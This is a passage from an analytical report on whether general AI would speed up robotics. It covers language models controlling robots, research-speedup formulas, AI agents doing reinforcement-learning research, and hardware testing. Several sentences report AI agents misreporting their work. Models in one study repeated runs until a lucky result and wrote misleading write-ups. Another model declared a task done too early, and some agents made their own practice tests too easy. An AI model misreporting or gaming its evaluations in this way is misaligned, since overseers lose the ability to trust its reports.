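The main objection is that some of the necessary information has to be measured, however intelligent the system is. Two bolts can look identical even though one turns freely and the other has rusted in place. A model could infer from photographs and textbooks what range of friction to expect, but not the value for a particular bolt. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a robot pushed most objects into position every time without retraining, but engineers still had to adjust a few mass and stiffness settings for the real hardware.

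However, a robot can often take the measurement itself while it works. If a 300-gram object starts to slip when each finger presses with 2 newtons, the formula for grip force gives a friction coefficient of about 0.74. Kedia and colleagues' policy does something similar without explicit calculation. It receives the tool's position and a rough box around the handle, but not its weight or friction, and uses its memory of the last few movements to adapt to how the tool responds. A simulator for training such a policy therefore needs a realistic range of bolts but not an exact copy of the one in front of the robot.

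This answer works only if the robot can detect the slip, which brings back the problem of touch, and if the first attempt does no damage, such as shearing a bolt. It also assumes that the simulator's equations are right and only their parameters are unknown. For rubber seals, old adhesive or a bundle of cables, the equations may be inaccurate or too slow to run thousands of times. An AGI could probably improve them, but it would have to test them against real materials. That could still be much quicker than recording every task, because one good model of rubber would work for every job that involves rubber.

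Better simulators would also help less with designing the hands themselves. Inference Magazine points out that simulation poorly predicts how a touch sensor holds up after a month of hard use.

An experiment could largely settle the dispute over controllers. An AI system would build simulators, and a policy for a dexterous hand would train only in them. The robot would then handle real objects that were new to both the AI system and the policy, including soft and tightly fitting ones. If it succeeded about as often as in simulation, and the hand was good enough, designing a controller for such jobs could take only as long as the computing and a few checks.

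Existing projects each cover part of this. *MolmoB0T* used no real robot data, but people built its simulator and the successful tasks were simple. Kedia and colleagues used a dexterous hand and unfamiliar tools, but all the tools were rigid. Yang and colleagues had an AI agent build the scenes, but these copied the places where they tested the robot. They also started from a model already trained on real data and 45 human demonstrations. If instead AI-built simulators kept improving and policies still failed at connectors and cables until someone added recordings of real contact, measurement would be the bottleneck.

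## Tests of general-purpose AI models at the controls

AI companies build their main language models for work at a computer, but in 2026 several groups connected such models to robots. The results are the most direct evidence on Binder's premise that the abilities used in remote work carry over to operating machinery. Scores rose quickly during the year, but they depended heavily on the other software between the model and the motors, so a success rate means little without a description of what that software did.

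### Direct control of arms and legs

Anthropic published a wide-ranging comparison in July 2026. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models, half of them versions of Anthropic's Claude. The simulated robots included toy problems such as a balancing pendulum, an arm with seven joints, and two machines from Unitree: the four-legged Go2, with 12 joints, and the G1 humanoid, with 29. The researchers also ran informal trials on a real Go2. The models controlled the robots in four ways:

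| Interface | What the model does | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every movement or motor torque, one step at a time | 5.5% success with the arm; kept the Go2 balanced but couldn't stand it up |
| Written controller | Writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the reward and the network, then trains a policy for up to four hours | Reasonable at standing the Go2 up; never stood the G1 up |
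| Trained policy | Steers a ready-made walking policy, or accepts and edits the movements a VLA proposes | 54 out of 100 on navigation; far more success with the arm than under direct control |

The arm's tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, were set in a simulated kitchen. Under direct control, a model received camera images and force readings from the gripper and output the gripper's next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Partial progress improved more clearly than success rates did. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach and grasp the right object.

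The humanoid was harder still, and no model stood it up from the floor even once. Slow reactions did not cause these failures, because Berman and colleagues stopped the simulated clock while a model worked out its next command, and a controller that a model has written or trained runs at full speed once it is finished. Faster chips alone would therefore not have got the robot off the floor. In real time, slow reactions would have been enough to make the models fail, since balancing takes about 83 decisions a second and they managed between 0.2 and 0.4.

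The clock kept running in the arm tests, but an arm fixed to a bench can wait ten seconds for its next command without falling over. Speed therefore explains little of its failure rate either. A larger problem was that the models often couldn't tell exactly where things were.

### Seeing where things are

Berman and colleagues tried several visual aids for the arm. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects made little difference, but a cursor helped much more. The model could move a small red cross around the gripper camera's image to get the identity and distance of whatever lay under it. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. For the walking robots, adding a compass heading to each image helped every model.

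The models had similar trouble steering the real Go2. None could guide it round a loop of office corridors using its camera alone, because they missed openings or treated the robot as having turned when it hadn't. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a small bin, judged it to be safely to the left, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

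In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026), Tsui, Fang and Hwu removed the need for vision by letting Claude Opus 4.5 read the exact position of every object from the simulator. Without any human demonstrations, the model wrote a script for the robot, ran it, looked at what went wrong and revised it. It solved 85.7% of the tasks in ManiSkill3, 96% in MetaWorld and 84.9% in LIBERO, the collection that Berman and colleagues adapted for their kitchen.

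Opus 4.5 was also one of the models that scored 5.5% or less when Berman and colleagues had it control the arm from images. Tsui and colleagues' agent had other advantages besides exact positions. It named a target position, and existing software moved the gripper there. It could also reset the scene and try again, and it averaged between 2 and 26 attempts per task, depending on the difficulty. With a limit of ten attempts, its success rate on LIBERO was 70.6%. The comparison still shows that Opus 4.5's low score was not due to an inability to plan an ordinary pick-and-place job.

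Even with exact positions, the agent never inserted a peg and succeeded at plugging in a charger at most 60% of the time. These tasks require sub-centimetre precision, and the hole's position is not enough to determine how a robot should respond when the peg catches on the rim.

Other experiments confirm that a model can look strong or weak depending on what it sees and which commands it can give. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests when it chose movements based on the camera images, but only 25% of the time on the simpler test when it had to use a text description to choose from a menu of ready-made movements. Simplifying the interface can therefore also remove information the model needs.

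A weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes software that lets a model request distances and possible grips. With it, Google's lightweight Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 77.8% on a harder variant of LIBERO, compared with 61.1% for Astra using ordinary images.

A model that responds safely to a written description of a situation can also act unsafely when it has to recognise that situation through a camera. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five recent Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written scenarios, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. These scenarios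 were designed to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in real homes.

### Supervising a trained policy

A language model that can't move a robot well might still be able to supervise a policy that can. Berman and colleagues paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it. All the models did far better this way than when they controlled the robot directly. But on 40 tasks that MolmoAct already knew, every pair did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models kept overriding good proposals. Mythos Preview was the strongest model overall, but it did worse here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it intervened too often.

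The researchers then set three new tasks that MolmoAct had never completed by itself. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 now did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts. Supervision therefore reduced performance on tasks the policy could already do well and improved it on tasks the policy struggled with. The test was small, with 36 attempts per model.

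By September, supervision was helping much more. The robotics company Galbot compared Astra, the VLA π0.5, and the two together in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Each result below comes from 50 simulated attempts, except π0.5's on RoboDojo, which Galbot calculated from published scores.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
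| RoboLab: mostly picking and placing with one arm (success) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboDojo: ten tasks, including folding clothes and building a tower (success) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten tasks with dexterous hands (score, with credit for partial completion) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

On the simple tasks, Astra did better without the VLA, which had not been trained on them. On RoboDojo, Astra and the VLA worked best together, although Astra supplied only about 14% of the movements. It mostly left π0.5 in control and intervened to correct a target or recover from a slip.

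With dexterous hands, Astra alone scored less than half as much as a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. Sometimes it closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or tried to lift with a weak two-finger grip. It also did worse than specially trained policies at moving an object around within the hand. But it was again useful as a supervisor, raising the score from 44 to 62 by changing about 12% of the movements. It could often recognise and correct a failed grasp, even though it was poor at producing the finger movements itself.

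### A simulated humanoid that could already walk

Another test has a much better headline result. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) had nine models control a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

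Four months earlier, no model could get a G1 off the floor, but the two results measure different skills. In the November test, all nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. A weak model could hardly have done that by coordinating 29 joints itself, so a ready-made controller almost certainly handled balance and walking while the language model chose where to go. The fair comparison is with Berman and colleagues' fourth interface, where Mythos Preview steered a walking policy and scored 54 out of 100 on navigation. Even that comparison is loose, because their courses included mazes and invisible walls. Neither set of results is evidence that language models have learned to balance a humanoid.

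The 61 successes were also concentrated in a few tasks. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of navigation, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. Across all nine models, only five dishes went into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry went into the washing machine. The piano and abacus tasks test whether a model can work out an answer and then press the right key or slide the right bead, which suits a language model. Fitting the part onto the cart shows more impressive handling, though Astra had practised it and the simulator had to represent only stiff parts.

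Project Fetch, a pair of experiments by Anthropic with robot quadrupeds, depended on a similar division of work. In the first, according to Tsui and colleagues, Claude helped people program the robot, and teams with Claude finished sooner and wrote much more code. In the second, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving*, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and completed every task that at least one human team had finished. This is good evidence that a model can do the engineering needed to connect to an unfamiliar robot and direct it, but weak evidence about motor control, because the Go2's built-in controller does the walking.

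### How slow the models are

Pausing the simulator hides how slow the models are. Balance requires 83 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times the rate the models achieved without extended reasoning in Berman and colleagues' tests. With high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per reply.

Galbot tried to have Astra guide a humanoid over an obstacle course, but none of five attempts reached the goal. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, so half a minute of walking would have taken nearly three hours. In another test, Astra had to control a quadruped's walk at 50 commands a second, and slow replies ended the run after five seconds, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

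Astra's slowness did less harm in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint study by several research teams in which it directed a real humanoid's handling of objects while a fast controller kept the robot upright. To match a human pilot, who sends a few commands a second, a language model would need to respond roughly ten times faster than the quickest replies in Berman and colleagues' tests, and about a hundred times faster than Astra's 40 seconds. Sending movements in chunks narrows the gap, and the joint study found that letting Astra vary the length of each chunk improved its results and required fewer calls to the model.

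Astra is also expensive to run. Over 50 RoboDojo attempts, it used 1.13 billion tokens when it worked alone and 625 million when π0.5 proposed the movements. That comes to about $23 and $12 per attempt, respectively, at the joint study's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens. Few factories would pay that much to sort objects into a bin. The price of running a given model has tended to fall, but a robot controlled from a distant data centre would still need a small model on board in case its internet connection failed, Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Shen said in an interview for *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

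### Does control come with general ability?

The best evidence that general AI progress carries over to robot control is the rate of improvement. On Berman and colleagues' test, the overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, both of which they describe as chat models with no robotics training. Progress then accelerated. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks the leading system's odds of beating π0. Those odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months, by which time general language models held the top two places. On precision tasks, the leader's odds showed no measurable improvement for a year, then rose 21-fold.

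This is strong evidence that general-purpose models can move a gripper to the right place. Astra scored 98% on RoboLab without a learned robot policy. Its only help was standard software, of a kind engineers have had for decades, that converts a gripper position into joint angles and drives the motors there. However, OpenAI employs roboticists, and if Astra's training included many robot recordings, its success would partly reflect ordinary robot training rather than general ability.

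Control of contact has lagged behind. In October, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported a simulated contest in which four leading general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model had lacked knowledge that an instruction could supply, but instructions would not have fixed the failures in Galbot's tests, where the fingers pushed objects away.

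The need for ready-made controllers is therefore a serious objection mainly for work with fingers, since good walking policies already exist. For finger skills, the joint study found a possible alternative to training a new policy. Before each test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs, with no change to its weights. With this package and up to ten times the usual number of steps, it completed 87.3% of a set of simulated tasks with dexterous hands. But the packages helped little on tasks unlike those demonstrated, so this method still needs recordings of roughly the right job.

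### From simulation to real robots

Simulators make it easy to give a model extra steps. On RoboDojo, Astra's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, when it was allowed ten times as many steps, because it kept correcting its mistakes. The joint study also tested Astra on eight real robot set-ups, where repeated correction no longer worked. A real arm has mechanical and safety limits, so it can't keep pushing at a part until it fits, and some mistakes can't be undone. Demonstrations for Astra to study were also expensive to collect.

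Astra still did well at picking objects up from a table, and it deliberately moved the camera to get a better view. It struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In tests on a real arm reported by 虎嗅网, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. The samples are small, but the puzzle-piece failures match the peg-insertion failures in January, when the model had exact positions and unlimited attempts.

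Most of these simulated tests also leave out events that happen while the model is thinking. The joint study built a prototype test that includes them by keeping the simulation running. Astra's picture of the scene was sometimes out of date before the robot began to move. Astra also lost track of the side effects of its actions, such as a refrigerator left open. Without demonstrations to study, it had trouble with unfamiliar mechanisms, which a robot doing repairs would encounter all the time.

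## Whether AI research labor would speed up robotics

An AGI that was bad at controlling robots could still do robotics research, such as inventing training methods, improving simulators and designing better robot hands. How much time this would save depends on how much of the research has to wait for something physical to happen.

AI is already speeding up AI research. In a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR's central estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for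 "dramatic" acceleration. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*.

AI research labor may speed up robotics less than it speeds up language model research. Experiments on language models run entirely on chips, but to test a robot's fingertip, somebody has to mould it, mount it and run it until it wears out.

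### A formula for the speedup

Robotics research includes work done wholly in a computer, such as writing learning algorithms, building simulators and drawing parts. It also includes making prototypes, running trials on real robots and testing how long components last. If *s* is the share of calendar time that physical work takes, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

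Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, four of them spent on physical trials, so that *s* is 0.4. If AI does the computer work 100 times faster, the other six years shrink to about three weeks. The programme still takes just over four years, a speedup of about 2.5. Making the AI another ten times faster would save only 20 more days. Halving the time spent on physical trials would save two years and raise the speedup to about 4.9.

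| Physical share of the time (*s*) | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nobody seems to have measured *s* for robotics, and it must vary a lot between projects. It is close to zero for a walking policy that learns in simulation and works on the first real robot. For a new kind of artificial muscle, it could be most of the project's time.

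The formula also assumes that extra thinking can't replace physical trials. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses a more flexible version for AI research, where the scarce input is computing power:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is the scarce input, *L* is research labour and α is the weight on the scarce input. The constant ρ measures how easily labour can replace the scarce input. Setting ρ to −1, *K* to 1, *L* to *k* and α to *s* gives the speedup formula above. As ρ rises towards zero, labour becomes a better substitute, and the maximum speedup rises steeply. With a weight of 0.4 on physical work, the maximum is 2.5 when ρ is −1, about 10 when it is −0.4, and nearly 100 when it is −0.2. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so they hardly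 narrow the range of possible maximum speedups.

Forethought expects labour to be an unusually good substitute for computing power in AI research, because researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and design better ones, and because only one of several routes to better AI has to work. Some of this applies to robotics, where engineers can abandon a hand that is clearly failing or use an ordinary motor instead of developing a new artificial muscle. Smaller experiments are less useful for robots, because a half-size finger heats up and wears differently from a full-size one. Better algorithms also let each AI experiment use less computing power, as Forethought points out, but they can't make rubber age faster in a durability test.

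### Rewards and training code written by AI

The clearest examples of AI doing robotics research come from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns to maximise a reward that someone has to write. A carelessly written reward produces strange behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded only for forward speed may learn to dive forward and fall.

Eureka, a system from 2023, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for training simulated robots. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as code, and a simulator trains a policy with each one. The model then reads statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training and writes a better batch (*When the World Is the Test Suite*, 2026). According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

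However, a reward that works in simulation can be useless outside it. When researchers used Eureka without randomizing the physics or telling the model to write a safe reward, a real four-legged robot running the resulting policy had a speed of 0.0 metres a second. A successor, DrEureka, also had the language model choose the ranges over which to randomize the physics. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that DrEureka's policies walked on a real robot without further training. The fix was more computer work, which AI could also do, but confirming that it worked required a real robot.

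Later systems gave the AI visual feedback and more of the work. Eureka read only numbers, whereas the Reward Design Agent in *RDA* (2026) examines images of the trained robot to see what went wrong. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, an AI judge gave the agent 0.70 for how well the robot's behaviour matched the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's method. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra to serve as a baseline. Astra built the environment and the evaluation as well as the reward, whereas the original Eureka used existing test environments.

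*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a project in which Claude, given broad directions, ran more than 70 simulated experiments to teach a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. Much of its work was troubleshooting. Training runs kept freezing, and Claude ruled out several explanations before tracing the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. It also copied four useful reward terms from public code. The best policy had a speed error of 0.263, which five repeat runs reproduced. The error in an abandoned approach had stayed above 1.4, mostly because the robot stood still.

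This is ordinary research work, and an AI that did it 100 times faster would save a laboratory months. Nvidia now supplies ready-made instructions that help coding agents build robot simulations, tune their physics and set up training. But Khandelwal and Gupta's project ran only in simulation, and Claude avoided the stairs instead of solving the problem they posed. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models that trained their own controllers also failed to get a humanoid to stand up, even in simulation.

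### AI researchers with real robots

A real robot can't run a trial faster than real time, but a laboratory can run many robots at once. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and a coding agent. People first helped the agents write programs that put the objects back after each attempt and checked whether the attempt had succeeded. Each task required a few minutes of example recordings, and the programs then worked on every station. The agents then worked without human help, reading research papers, rewriting the training code, testing their ideas on the arms and copying one another's improvements.

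The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as sliding pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight tries allowed in each attempt. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. The time needed to learn to insert pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

Eight times as many robots made the research only about two and a half times faster. By Amdahl's law, that is what would happen if nearly a third of the work could not be divided among them. The robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for a reply from the language model, so they were not the main constraint. In larger teams, the agents spent more of their time reading about each other's work, and each robot was busy for even less of the day. A faster AI would reduce this idle time,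 and the physical share of the time may be fairly small for tasks that take seconds to try.

Success in simulation was again a poor predictor of success on real robots. Three different coding agents learned to push the block in simulation by writing and revising control programs, but two of them failed when they used the same approach on real arms, where friction and the movement of the objects varied from one trial to the next.

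In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for other reasons an AI's research results might mislead it. Their agents had up to 12 hours to practise each of five tasks on a real two-armed robot, and had to reset the scene themselves. A person then set up ten new scenes to test each finished program. With credit for partial success, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70%, GPT-6 Astra 41% and Claude Opus 5 36%.

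The agents had done much better in practice. In six cases an agent had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then handled all ten new scenes, and two handled only four. The agents had made their own practice too easy. When Opus 5 reset the T-shaped block, the block needed to turn more than 90 degrees in only 10 of 64 starts, compared with six of the ten scenes a person set up. Agents also drew permanent rules from single mishaps. After one bad reach, an agent might forbid the arm from ever going that far again, although tilting the gripper would have solved the problem.

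These are errors of judgement that a better AI could correct without new hardware. Until then, people have to check the AI's results on real robots, which adds physical work. Practice also wore through the robots' gripper pads, which never happens in simulated research.

In the same project, a Fable 5.1 agent learned to type numbers on a keypad with a SharpaWave hand in two and a half hours, training only on the real hand. It typed the first 100 digits of pi three times, at about five keys a second, with one mistake in total. The researchers later found it difficult to build an accurate simulation of the hand. Learning directly on hardware can therefore be faster than simulating it, at least when each attempt takes a fraction of a second, does no damage and has an obvious right answer, but few repairs meet all three conditions.

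### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

The other way to reduce physical work is to choose more informative trials. If an AI learned as much from each trial as a person learns from two, it could halve the number of trials.

The best measurement of this ability comes from machine learning rather than robotics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Every attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a given result with 2.3 times less computing than the best expert attempt on each task, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.4. For leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

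If the same advantage applied to physical trials, the four years in the earlier example would shrink to about 21 months, and the overall speedup would rise from 2.5 to about 5.6. The actual gain would probably be smaller. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with precise scores that usually took under ten minutes to calculate. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. Hardware research usually lacks a precise score, because a good hand has to be strong, sensitive, cheap and durable, and engineers must decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

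Models were also worse than experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This would be a more serious weakness in a robot laboratory, where supposedly identical grippers differ and each changes as it wears.

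An AI might avoid some trials by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that other researchers had proposed. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a baseline that repeats the previous score and the limit on accuracy set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by late 2030. However, those predictions draw on a huge written record of similar machine-learning experiments, and the record for soft robot skins is far smaller.

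Picking the best idea from a list may be harder than improving one through repeated tests. A laboratory that can afford to build only one of ten proposed robot hands needs a good ranking. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on recent language-processing papers, and a separate agent attempted them all. The models' first choices were better than random ones, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first.

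Inventing a new method is a further step. None of the 540 TasteVal submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the test may not have required a new method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, directly tested whether AI models could invent a new way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to match the gain from a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a lucky result, and their write-ups misleadingly suggested success. Newer models that already knew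 the published method still couldn't match it, so implementing an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

This test covered a single problem in language-model training and used models that are not AGI. Because an AGI could, by definition, do nearly everything a machine-learning researcher does at a computer, the results are mainly evidence about how much robotics will speed up *before* AGI. They also show which of the models' habits would slow robotics research if they persisted. Owen and Bye could expose a lucky result by checking the training runs, but a laboratory running a durability study might have to build the part again and wait another month.

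### Artificial skin and muscles as a test case

To see what better hardware would require, Inference Magazine looked at a robotics programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The projects try to replace three weak parts of today's robots:

- **Touch sensors.** One group has made a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in a single skin. Another locates pressure from changes in voltage across a continuous conducting sheet, and another uses changes in magnetic fields.
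- **Muscles.** Alternatives to electric motors include stacked layers that squeeze liquid droplets when a current flows, braided sleeves that make air-powered muscles more precise, and a rubbery material that contracts like muscle but so far needs a very high voltage.
- **Gearboxes.** Two projects use arrangements of magnets to move joints without gears. Another is developing clutches so that several joints can share one gearbox.

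An AI could help with all of these. It could suggest materials, arrange the sensors so that the wiring still fits when the skin bends, or search through thousands of magnet layouts. Inference Magazine objects that the models guiding such a search depend on experimental data, and that a new sensor would still need its month of hard use. It concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of design cycles without eliminating them. The time needed to make and test prototypes would then limit progress.

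AI could probably help some projects more than others. Engineers can already calculate magnetic forces accurately, so the design of a magnetic joint could be nearly finished before anyone builds one. It is much harder to calculate how a new rubber will crack after a million bends, because that depends on impurities, dirt and small manufacturing flaws.

A fingertip skin might need six rounds of design, each with two months of computer work, a month to make the samples and a month to wear them out, for a total of two years. An AI that did the computer work 100 times faster would cut this to about a year. If the laboratory also made ten versions at once, it might need only two rounds, which would take about four months. Testing more samples in parallel couldn't bring the total below two months, because the final version would take a month to make and then have to survive a month of use.

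Engineers can shorten some durability tests by working a part harder than normal. A hand that closes once a second instead of every five seconds completes a million grips in 12 days. But faster movement heats the motors and may cause failures that would never happen in ordinary use. Glue and rubber also deteriorate with age, which a shorter test leaves less time to reveal. For parts that must last for years, a laboratory has to rely on these tests and accept some risk of being wrong.

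Two months, or even two years, is short compared with the decades that some sceptics expect. Physical testing sets a minimum time for each design cycle, so it would cause a very long lag only if the work needed many cycles that couldn't overlap. That could happen if a better hand needed a new muscle, the muscle needed a new material, and engineers couldn't design each part until the one it depended on worked. One of Inference Magazine's readers expects a substantial delay because people would have to build the factories and do the laboratory work before robots could take over. Many of the people AGI displaced from computer jobs could help with this work by making and testing prototypes under its direction.

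### Bypassing today's methods, or designing during production

AI might also develop a new approach to robot learning instead of speeding up the current one. A better language model currently does little for most robot policies, because the small model they use to recognise objects and interpret instructions is already good enough at both. Figure's Helix, for example, used a model with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. Progress therefore depends mostly on collecting robot data.

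A sufficiently capable AI could avoid that process by building more accurate simulators, recovering the missing hand movements and forces from existing video, or inventing a training method that needs far less data. In the formula, *s* for controllers would then fall almost to zero.

AI research labor could speed up robotics, but there is no such trend yet. Coding agents have had a limited effect on robotics, perhaps because progress requires real-world data that nobody has yet collected. But today's agents also failed Owen and Bye's test, which involved no robots, so they may just lack research ability that AGI would have. Even complete success would improve robots' controllers but not their bodies, so worn gripper pads would need replacing just as often.

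Supporters of a short lag think it doesn't require a leap of this kind, because most of the remaining work is engineering rather than new science and can proceed while factories are building robots. Early robots wouldn't have to be perfect. AGI would operate them, identify where they failed and design the next version, while people kept doing the hardest tasks. Thousands of working robots would also be a much larger test fleet than any laboratory has.

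Suppose it takes five years to build enough robots, and the remaining design work would take human researchers ten. The research has to go twice as fast to finish by then. If AI does the computer work 100 times faster, the speedup formula implies that this is possible as long as physical work takes up less than about half of the ten-year schedule. If the design work would take people 20 years, the physical share has to be below about a quarter, or AI has to reduce the number of trials.

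Even then, design and production could not fully overlap. A company can remotely update the control policy on every robot it has sold, but it can't replace their gearboxes that way. If a joint turns out to fail after nine months, the factory will already have made nine months' worth of them. A part based on a new material would also need its own production line, which nobody could build until the material worked. Designing during production is therefore safest for software and easily replaced parts, such as fingertips and grippers, and riskiest for motors and joints deep inside the machine.

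## Robots at work: reliability, speed and wear

A prototype that completes a task once is still a long way from being a useful worker. A company that buys a robot needs it to repeat the task thousands of times, at a reasonable pace and without constant repairs. Small failure rates matter much more over a long job than in a demonstration. If a job has *n* steps and the robot gets each one right with probability *p*, then

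chance of finishing the job = *p*^*n*

A robot that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.9% increases that to about 90%. A robot that looks almost perfect in a ten-second clip could therefore fail most hour-long repairs.

### Noticing and correcting mistakes

The formula assumes that a single slip ruins the whole job. People drop screws all the time, but they pick them up and carry on. Suppose a robot notices and undoes a fraction *r* of its failed steps, then tries again with the same chance of success. Its chance of eventually completing a step is

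*s* = *p* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*))

The table shows how often it would then finish a 100-step job.

| Success per attempt (*p*) | No recovery | Recovers from 50% of mistakes | Recovers from 90% | Recovers from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost never | 0.4% | 33% | 89% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Recovering from 90% of mistakes helps a robot about as much as making 90% fewer. Recovery depends largely on noticing a mistake and working out what to do next, neither of which requires better fingers. A more intelligent controller might therefore help most with recovery, even with today's hands.

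Language models can already do some of this. *Robo-Harness K1* describes a simulated test in which a Google model had to make a two-armed robot lift a wooden roller. The model corrected an impossible target for the left arm after the planning software returned an error. It also reported the job finished too early, but the simulator rejected the report and the model went on to complete the lift. In a factory, a scale or another camera would have to check that the job was done.

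Models are also getting better at judging robots' actions. Anthropic found that newer models were better at recognising when a policy's proposed movement would fail. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its monitoring model was 91.3% accurate at identifying when an event happened in a video, with an average error of about a second. The same model was much worse at judging how far a task had progressed. According to gmagazine, it assigned video frames to the correct one of five stages 57.4% of the time.

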